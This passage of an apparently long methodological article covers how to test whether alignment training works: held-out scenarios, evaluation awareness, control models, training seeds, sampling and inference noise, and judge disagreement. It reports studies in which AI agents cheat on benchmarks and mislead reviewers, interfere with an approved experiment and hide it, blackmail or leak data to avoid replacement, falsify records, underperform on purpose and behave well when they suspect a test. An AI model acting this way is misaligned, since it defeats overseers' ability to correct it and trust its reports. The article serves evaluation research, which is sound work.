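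A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one group). The only cheating attempt to reach the top three for its failure was a lucky re-run, and none became a reported result. The monitor may have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

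A test held out in one experiment may not be held out in the next. In a later part of the study, an agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was optimising the Petri audit score, so the 65% is not a held-out result.

New scenarios are more informative once developers have worked on a test for a year. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures after Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail behaviour in its own models. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. The researchers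 searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so these rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs. They do show that a good score on the old test left other problems undetected.

### Prompts that resemble the training context

New and distant scenarios can miss failures that depend on a cue from the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models trained on deliberately bad data, such as code with security holes, together with three common fixes for the broad misbehaviour that such data causes:

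- Developers can mix the bad data with ordinary, harmless conversations.
- They can train on harmless conversations afterwards.
- They can change the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable, for example by having the user ask for insecure code to use in a class.

The researchers tested each model with eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then asked the same questions with a cue from the training data. For the first two fixes, the cue was an instruction in the system prompt to write the answer as a Python string. For the third, it was a note that the answer was for teaching materials.

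| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% harmless conversations mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

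The size of the effect varies widely. Harmless training afterwards removed nearly all the misbehaviour in GPT-4o, with or without the cue. The teaching requests left a clear problem in GPT-4.1 but hardly any in GPT-4o. Mixing is the most worrying case, because a developer who ran only the usual questions would have considered the model safe. When the cue was present, the misbehaviour also extended to harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code.

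Some of the cues would be hard to guess. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt the persona of Hitler, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They aimed to confine the persona to this prompt. Most of the models rarely or never showed the persona without a system prompt, but almost always did with the original one. They also showed it fairly often when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs.

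These were small fine-tuning experiments on data that the researchers knew to be bad. Developers of a large model may not know which of their data is harmful, or therefore which cues to try. Dubiński and colleagues cite related evidence from a more realistic setting, in which a model at Anthropic had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

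A test of generalisation therefore needs prompts close to the training data as well as distant ones. The scenarios can still be held out, because a tester can add a feature of the training data, such as a template, a typical system prompt or a set of tool definitions, to a scenario that poses a new ethical problem. The tester should also give the same prompts to the original model, because an odd system prompt may cause bad answers by itself. In the experiments with insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless system prompts produced misaligned answers in the affected models but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

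### When the model recognises the test

A model is evaluation-aware when it recognises that it is being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will score well even on new scenarios.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) traced this kind of reasoning through the training of OpenAI's o3 model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on the company's alignment research blog. They compared successive versions of the model on the same alignment tests, mostly from a 2025 study by Schoen and others, and used a judge model to read its written reasoning. The share of responses that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The model was not trained on alignment scenarios during this stage, so the increase did not come from practice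 on similar tests.

The researchers also counted metagaming, their term for a broader kind of reasoning in which the model considers how someone might grade or monitor it. The next table compares a late version from capability training with the released o3, which had also received safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after safety training | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
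| Falsifying records under pressure | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming to avoid a penalty for high scores | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The large apparent improvement in the first row may mean that the model learned to act well for the right reasons, or that it learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet distinguish the two. In the second row, both rates rose, so safety training did not reliably reduce either one. The comparison covers everything that changed between the two versions, so it can't isolate the effect of a particular training method.

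The same difficulty arises with other models. According to Forkast, a technology news site, the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This fall might mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of those it recognises.

Unprompted mentions of being tested and recognition of the test when asked can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it was in a test in 11.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% for Opus 4.6. When the evaluators asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified the test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the question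 may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while it was working.

Examining a model's activations doesn't yet reliably reveal whether it recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary user prompts better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, but not to mention testing in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations with three families of methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method in each family had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72.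 The symbol appeared mostly on exam-style questions and almost never in agentic tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods would work on scenarios such as blackmail.

Whether awareness changes behaviour seems to depend on the model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of tests. In some cases, the model then took more misaligned actions. The 2025 study by Schoen and others also found that adding or removing thoughts about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open reasoning models in which similar changes had at most small effects. Models that suspect a test can also still misbehave. Lynch and colleagues report that in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly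 interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test and 4 of the 8 in which it stated no suspicion. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made a difference.

A simple formula shows how much is at stake. If the model recognises a share *a* of the runs as a test, then:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

In the worked case, the trained model failed in 10 of 200 runs, or 5%. Suppose it recognised the test in 120 runs and behaved well in all of them. The 10 failures would then come from the other 80 runs, a rate of 12.5%. If the untrained model never recognised the test, its 12% failure rate would be the right comparison, and training would have taught the model to detect tests without making it any safer.

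This is the worst case, and a tester can't confirm it just by removing the runs in which the model mentions a test. The model may have recognised other tests without saying so, and the scenarios it recognises may differ from the rest in how tempting they are. Changing the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same gives better evidence. If testers can't do this convincingly, it may be right to draw no conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a Claude model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

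### The checks in order

The first two checks have to happen before training, because a tester can't restore a held-out set after the developers have used it. The later checks need the trained model and require more resources.

1. **Separate the scenarios.** Set aside one group for choosing between methods and another for a single final test. Record which people and which models wrote each group.
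2. **Compare the training data with the test.** Look for shared scenarios, templates and generators, and for the same underlying structure, such as a strong goal combined with an unethical shortcut. Check whether the test was public before the model finished pretraining. If there is a close match, describe the result as a near-test score.
3. **Count the attempts.** Log every method and every re-run that the team scored, including the failures. Fix the choice of method before opening the final group, and report the new score even if it is worse.
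4. **Add cues from training.** Put the templates, system prompts and formats of the training data into some of the held-out scenarios, and run the original model on the same prompts.
5. **Run an open-ended audit.** Have an auditor invent new scenarios, preferably without seeing the training data, and make no further choices between methods with the results.
6. **Measure awareness in two ways.** Count how often the model mentions a test unprompted, then ask it about the same scenarios afterwards. Record the strength of the suspicion as well, as the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does by separating mentions of testing from a stated belief that the scenario is a safety evaluation.
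7. **Change awareness and repeat the test.** Remove unrealistic details from the scenarios or, with access to the model's activations, suppress its awareness directly. If the misalignment rate rises, the original score was probably too optimistic about ordinary use. If it stays the same, that is some reassurance, provided that the change really did reduce awareness.

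## Controls and repeated training runs

Even if a model does well on new scenarios and doesn't recognise them as tests, the reason may be unrelated to the values in its training data. In the worked case, any extra training might have lowered the misalignment rate, or this training run might have gone well by chance. To find out, developers have to train other models for comparison and repeat the original training.

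### What to compare the trained model with

The simplest comparison, and the only one in the worked case, is with the same model before alignment training. It shows that the model didn't already behave this well, but not which part of the training made the difference.

| Comparison model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The model before alignment training | The model already behaved well |
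| A model trained on as much unrelated data | Any extra training would have helped |
| A model trained on the opposite values | Any text on the subject would have helped |
| A model with only one of the training stages | One stage did all the work |

Baines and colleagues included a control model in their shipping experiment. They trained it on ordinary text, matching the number of tokens that the other two models received about the charter or about profit. They then trained all three models on the same demonstrations, which fit both motives. On new cases where the motives conflict, the control followed the charter 37% of the time, against 90% for the model trained on charter documents and 5% for the model trained on profit documents. Compared with ordinary text, the charter documents therefore raised charter-following by 53 percentage points and the profit documents lowered it by 32.

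When every demonstration favoured the charter, the control model, which had read only ordinary text, learned the five demonstrated clauses as completely as the model that had read about the charter.

A control can also isolate the effect of one part of the training data. About half of the charter documents worked through a concrete case. In a 12-billion-parameter model, charter-following was 22% after training on ordinary text and 65% after training on the usual documents, but only 37% when the researchers replaced the worked cases with the same amount of general description. Much of the effect seems to have come from examples of the behaviour, which are closer to demonstrations than to an explanation of values.

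Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the unrelated-data control in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They studied the opposite problem, where harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary questions and answers, and both then complied with more harmful requests. To separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself, they had the Llama model answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. This weakened its safety much less, so the content of the original answers was probably the main cause.

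The control with opposite values changed the conclusion of OpenAI's midtraining study, where documents about misaligned AI mostly did as well as documents about aligned AI. Tice and colleagues also tried removing the suspected cause of misalignment by filtering most text about AI out of the training data while keeping the total amount of data the same. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% on their main questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. This is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI contributes to misalignment than the result from their model with added misaligned documents, which did no worse than the baseline on the textbook questions.

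Developers also need to check that the model can still do the task, because a model that can no longer send emails will score perfectly on a test of whether it blackmails someone by email. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and chats that show the model acting on good values. The chats contained no tool calls, and the training sometimes made the model worse at using tools. Such a model may invent a reason for not using a tool, which is easy to mistake for a principled refusal.

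### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues' study of model spec midtraining combines several of these controls. The method first trains a model on documents that discuss its spec (the developer's written account of how it should behave and why), and then on demonstrations of that behaviour.

In the cheese experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a model on identical demonstrations (conversations about cheese), so the difference in what they learned had to come from the documents or from chance. Chance is unlikely, because the researchers trained each version with four seeds. They also trained versions on the documents without the demonstrations. Those versions showed the intended values less strongly on new topics, so the demonstrations also contributed.

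The more serious test used the email scenarios, in which a model might, for example, leak confidential information to stop the company from replacing it. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools, so their format was very different from the test's. The comparison method fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that included written reasoning about the spec, but not on the documents. Baines and colleagues later downloaded and retested the released models.

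| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-test | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

On Qwen2.5, the documents made a very large difference. Baines and colleagues, a separate team, also trained this model and measured a rate of 6% with the documents and 44% without, which strongly confirms the effect. On Qwen3, the demonstrations accounted for most of the reduction. The documents lowered the rate by a further 7 points in the original test and by only about 3 in the re-test. Li and colleagues write that neither stage alone came close to matching the two combined, but this fits Qwen2.5 much better than Qwen3.

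The study also controls for the length of the spec. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the one with reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment. The reasons did more to stop the model from twisting its own safety rules to justify harm, which Qwen2.5 did 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the reasons. The amount of text can't explain the difference between the two longer specs.

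Testing each stage alone also allows researchers to calculate whether the stages work together or merely add up:

interaction = (both stages − demonstrations only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose a model prefers the affordable option 30% of the time with neither stage, 45% after the documents only, 35% after the demonstrations only and 70% after both. The documents add 35 points when demonstrations follow and 15 when they don't, so the interaction is 20 points. An interaction of zero would mean that the documents made the model favour affordability directly, without changing what it learned from the demonstrations.

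Baines and colleagues calculated the interaction, here in percentage points, for an approximate reproduction of the cheese experiment on six open models:

| Model | Affordability | American culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve results were clearly above zero, one (Gemma on American culture) was marginally above zero, and the other five could easily be zero. The reproduction suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model and the value. However, it had only one training run per version, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, so it doesn't overturn the original result, which used four seeds.

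### Why a claim about a method needs several training runs

The training seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same recipe with another seed produces a somewhat different model. A company that wants to know how its finished model behaves only has to test that model, because users will never use the models that other seeds would have produced. But a claim that a training method reduces misalignment is about all the models the method could produce, and a single model is a sample of one. Testing that model with more scenarios and more responses measures its behaviour more precisely, but gives no information about the others.

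Suppose the developer in the worked case repeats the alignment training with four more seeds and also trains five control models on unrelated data:

| Training seed | Misalignment rate, alignment training | Misalignment rate, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 8% | 12% |
| Average | 9% | 10% |

If the developer had trained only with the first seed, it would have reported that alignment training halved the misalignment rate compared with the control, whereas with only the second seed, training would have seemed to increase the rate. Pairing each aligned model with each control gives 25 comparisons, and the aligned model has the lower rate in 15 of them and the higher rate in 10. The average rates differ by one point, which is small compared with the differences between runs of the same recipe.

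Fraser and colleagues found that real differences between seeds can be this large. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, where the harmfulness score is the share of requests the model fulfils. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through the same data scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Some of this range comes from randomness in the responses. Fine-tuning still raised harmfulness substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so one run would probably have been enough to detect the problem, but it would not have been enough to choose between two remedies that differ by a few points.

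Newer measurements are similar in size:

- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for several safety-training recipes on Qwen3-8B. The largest difference was 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful requests and 8 points for refusals of harmless ones.
- Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 small safety-trained models and found that a score from one model per recipe had a standard error of 3.44 points, against 1.99 with three, and that comparing single models reversed the ranking of two recipes 23.4% of the time.
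- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not about alignment, found that training variance was about twice as large as sampling variance.

All these models are small, and we don't know how well the figures carry over to the largest ones.

The shipping experiment gives another rough idea of the noise. Four controls based on the same 27-billion-parameter model were trained on 5, 19, 50 and 190 million tokens of ordinary text, and followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. The rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with the amount of text, so much of this spread is probably chance. With the most text, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 75% of the time, against 43% for the control, a difference well beyond the spread. With the least text, the rates were 48% and 40%, a difference that could easily be noise.

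Many studies still train each version of a model only once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data but repeats none of them because of the cost, and its authors acknowledge that their error bars leave out the variation between training runs. A single pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

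Other studies repeat only their most important experiments. Li and colleagues used four seeds for their main results but only one for their scaling curve, which varies the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. From this curve they estimate that the documents reduce the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of demonstration. These factors are much less certain than the finding that the documents helped at every size, because where a curve is nearly flat, a shift of two or three points in the misalignment rate can change the estimated number of demonstrations needed by a factor of several.

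Repeating only the last stage takes less compute, and Baines and colleagues did this for some of their models. It measures how much chance affects the final fine-tuning, but every repeat shares the chance effects of the same document-stage run.

### Testing again after further training

Developers often follow alignment training with other training, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and customers may later fine-tune the model. To find out whether the benefit of alignment training lasts, researchers can give the trained model and its control the same further training, then test both again.

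Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a difference that appeared only at this second test. They made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million tokens of one kind of text. Two copies were trained on web text, and the other four were each trained on one of mathematics, educational text, discussions of values, or safety text that criticises unsafe answers to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all six identically to refuse harmful requests. At this point, the copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, capability and following instructions.

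The researchers next trained all the copies to give the kind of answers that an AI rater prefers, which made them refuse less often as a side effect. They measured the change in two steps:

- Erosion = refusal rate before the further training − refusal rate after it
- Protection = erosion in the control − erosion in the other model

The web-text control lost 32.2 points and the safety-text model lost 24.0, so the protection was 8.2 points. When Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on arithmetic instead, the protection was 10.8 points. These are averages over three seeds. The fine-tuning and later training were repeated for each seed, but apparently the earlier training on 500 million tokens was not.

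Training on mathematics gave no protection, but training on educational text unrelated to safety gave some on two of the three refusal tests. A study that uses only one kind of unrelated text as a control could therefore over- or underestimate the effect of the values. Most of the protection from the safety text disappeared when the model was trained on web text afterwards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study of training for compassion, also suggests that data may have more influence when it comes last in training.

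The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests than the control did, so part of the lasting effect was a general tendency to refuse. A retest should therefore include harmless requests.

An effect can seem to fade because the trained model gets worse or because the control improves. Suppose that, in the worked case, further training on code raises the aligned model's rate from 5% to 6% and lowers the original model's from 12% to 7%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 1, but the aligned model has hardly changed. Its alignment training has become largely redundant, which is less worrying than if its rate had risen to 11%. Researchers therefore need to report all four rates as well as the gap.

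Tice and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning and preference training, misalignment fell in the models that had started with high rates but rose slightly in the model trained on aligned documents. They suspect that the later safety data was a poor match for their documents, because it dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content, while the documents were about deception and power seeking. The model trained on misaligned documents started out worse than the one trained on ordinary text but ended up better, so a test before the later training would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

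Whether alignment training generalises to new scenarios is separate from whether its effect survives further training, so an effect that fades may still have generalised at first. But people use the final model, so claims about its behaviour must be based on a test run after the further training. That test should again cover scenarios both close to and far from the alignment training data. If the benefit survives only on the close ones, the lasting effect is narrower than the first test suggested.

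What the later training rewards also matters. Training on arithmetic doesn't reward a model for abandoning its values, so fading after arithmetic suggests that the values were weakly established. Fading is less surprising after training that contradicts the values, though the amount needed is informative. Baines and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 by replacing some of the demonstrations that follow the spec documents with ones that violate the spec. They found that the documents gave limited protection. Replacing 2% of the demonstrations raised the misalignment rate from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in a model that had not read the documents. Replacing 20% raised it to 67%, the same as before any alignment training.

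Values can also lose their influence on behaviour even when the model can still recall them. In another version of the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning on cases where the charter and profit agree. The model with charter documents followed the charter only 8 points more often than the control. When the researchers let it reason in writing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the more profitable option.

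Alignment training may leave some trace even after the behaviour it taught has gone. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models learn alignment faster if they had it before and lost it through later fine-tuning. A developer who finds that an effect has faded may therefore be able to restore it by briefly repeating the alignment training at the end of training, but would then have to rerun the held-out test on the new model.

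## Why re-running the same test gives a different score

Training with the same recipe but a different seed produces a different model, and even a single finished model rarely gets exactly the same score twice. If the developer in the worked case repeated the whole test on the untrained model, the count might well differ from 24 failures in 200. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview of research, lists random sampling, hardware, the test environment and the scoring procedure as sources of variation. The company hosting a model can also make unannounced changes.

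Some of these effects average out over many runs, but others shift every score in the same direction. Repeating the test then makes the average more precise without correcting that error.

### Random sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / temperature)

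The tester chooses the temperature. Suppose the token that begins a refusal scores one unit higher than the one that begins a compliant answer, and no other token is likely. The model then starts with a refusal 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and about 97% at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Each token affects the ones after it, so one early choice can determine the whole response.

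In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much this affects refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests under 20 settings, made up of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. (A sampling seed fixes the random draws while the model writes and is separate from the training seed.) A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 settings.

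This measure is strict because one different label in 20 runs is enough to count a request as unstable, and more runs can only raise the figure. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were more unstable, with the most common label appearing in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. The results also depend on the choice of labels. The average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

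Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. When only the seed varied, across five seeds, 5.1% of requests changed label for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

The instability was also concentrated in borderline cases. In a closer analysis of the Llama model, 89.3% of requests that seemed to involve copyright were unstable in the stronger sense, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A test of difficult dilemmas will therefore tend to be noisier than a test of clear-cut cases, even with the same model and number of runs.

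In the worked case, the only visible sampling noise comes from the two scenarios that the untrained model failed in 2 of 5 runs. If their true failure rates are 40% and each of the other 38 scenarios always gives the same result, a single pass over the 40 scenarios would give a misalignment rate of 10% with probability 0.36, 12.5% with probability 0.48 and 15% with probability 0.16.

### Comparing a few runs with many

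Larsen also checked how often a single run gives the same label as the majority of all 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this analysis, the labels matched for 92.5% of requests. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. These figures combine runs at all four temperatures. With the temperature fixed, a single run agreed with the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

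A single run therefore gives the wrong label for about 7.5% of requests, if the 20-run majority is right. The error in the overall compliance rate is smaller than 7.5 percentage points, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

The agreement figures are also somewhat too high, because the runs being checked are part of the majority they are checked against. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, a single run would agree with the majority of five new runs 50% of the time. But if that run is one of the five, it agrees with their majority whenever at least two of the other four match it, which happens 69% of the time. With all 20 runs, agreement is always 100% because the majority is compared with itself.

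Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with averages in *When No Benchmark Exists*. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model plays the user in a multi-turn conversation with the tested model, and a judge model grades the tested model's behaviour. The tool converts these grades to a score from 0 to 100. The researchers ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times each and measured how far the average of fewer runs typically was from the average of all ten. For models with their safety training intact, the gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. They concluded that ten runs make the scores stable to within about one point.

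But the fall from 8.3 to 0.9 follows from arithmetic. Leaving out one of the ten runs moves the average by exactly one ninth of the distance between that run and the ten-run average. So whatever the data, the typical gap with nine runs is one ninth of the gap with one run, and 8.3 / 9 is about 0.9.

If the runs are independent and their scores roughly normal, the figure of 8.3 implies that a nine-run average typically lies about 3 points from the long-run average, and about 4 points from the average of ten new runs. Ten runs are probably still enough to detect the largest differences between models that Gautam and colleagues report, which are 14 points or more on a full set of 36 scenarios. They are too few to detect the smallest. For example, one model family scored 1.4 points higher at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion, while the scores of single passes had standard deviations of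 4.4 and 5.0 points.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different text because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps many more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

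A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests it is processing together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same request can give a different result in a different batch, even if re-running an identical batch gives the same result every time. On a busy server, the batch depends on what other people are sending. Fixing the sampling seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws.

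*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. From then on, the two responses can diverge completely. At higher temperatures, the effect adds to the sampling noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

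Larsen compared the text of responses generated at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. For Qwen, most differences in wording did not affect the label, which changed for only 9.2% of requests. Some of those changes came from the judge.

Processing requests one at a time removes only some of the variation. Many servers save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this with requests sent one at a time and in order, and found that the reuse changed some outputs. A score can therefore depend slightly on which prompts the server handled earlier. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of processors and the precision of the arithmetic can also change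 the accuracy of reasoning models.

Engineers can write software that gives a request the same result in every batch, but it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch had to be processed this way. That slowdown may be acceptable for a test with a few thousand responses, but testers who use a hosted model usually can't choose this option.

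Testing at temperature zero is also a poor way to reduce noise if people will use the model at a higher temperature. A model that fails a scenario in 40% of runs at the higher temperature may never fail it at temperature zero, or may fail it every time. The score would be more stable, but it wouldn't measure how often the model fails in normal use.

### Changes to the software or the hosted model

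Testers run a model with an inference engine, the software that loads the model's weights and generates text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with a standard reference. They kept the weights, prompts, temperature and processor the same and sent one request at a time. In the most extreme case, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference and 61.9% with the Ollama engine. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, the same model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

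Much of the largest gap came from two hidden settings. Ollama added a special token at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words by default. The penalty harms performance when a model needs to repeat numbers and phrases in its reasoning, and removing it alone raised the mathematics score by 11.7 points. After Pape and colleagues corrected such settings, the engines' numerical shortcuts still moved some scores by a few points, in no consistent direction.

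The change in an average score can understate how many answers changed. Ollama and the reference gave different answers to 27% of the mathematics questions, but their accuracy differed by less than that because some answers became right while others became wrong. In an alignment test, two engines could have the same misalignment rate but fail on different scenarios.

Using the same engine for every model doesn't remove the problem either. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), one engine matched the reference exactly for two small models but gave significantly different results for a third on 10 of 11 measures. If alignment training makes a model write longer answers, for example, the engine could affect the trained model differently from the original model.

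With a hosted model, the tester can't see most of this. The provider may update the weights, compress them to save memory, send some requests to another version, or change the text it adds around each prompt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports occasional differences across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service, even with fixed seeds. It also notes that the same open model can perform differently with different providers.

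The tester's own code can change too. A new version might cut off responses earlier, format prompts differently or use another rule to read the judge's verdicts. Larsen's program, for instance, looks for the first label in the judge's reply. If a judge began to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, the program could pick up a label that the judge had mentioned only to reject.

In the worked case, suppose the developer tested the untrained model in March and the trained one in June. Any change to the software or the judge in between would be included in the measured drop from 12% to 5%. The developer can fix this by testing both models again in the same period, alternating between them, so that a change affects both. Pape and colleagues advise treating any result from a hosted model as valid only for the time of the test.

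### Random disagreement by the judge

A judge model's verdicts vary for the same reasons as the responses it scores. Larsen's data isolates the judge's variation because some requests got exactly the same response five times. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, gave different labels to identical responses for 9 of 154 such requests with the Qwen model but only 1 of 643 with the Llama model, so the amount of noise evidently depends on what the judge reads.

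This variation is often larger when the judge has to choose between two similar answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that task. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the tasks had rates above 20%. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and varied their order, so these rates are probably higher than in a test that scores one response at a time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chat questions gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

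Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't always remove it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on safety comparisons at this setting. Most were almost perfectly consistent, but three changed 3.1–5.7% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the test.

Random errors of this kind largely cancel in an average. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a judge ten times on 200 responses per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Intervals this narrow are enough to separate good models from bad ones, but they are about as wide as the typical difference between neighbours in the ranking.

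### Systematic error by the judge

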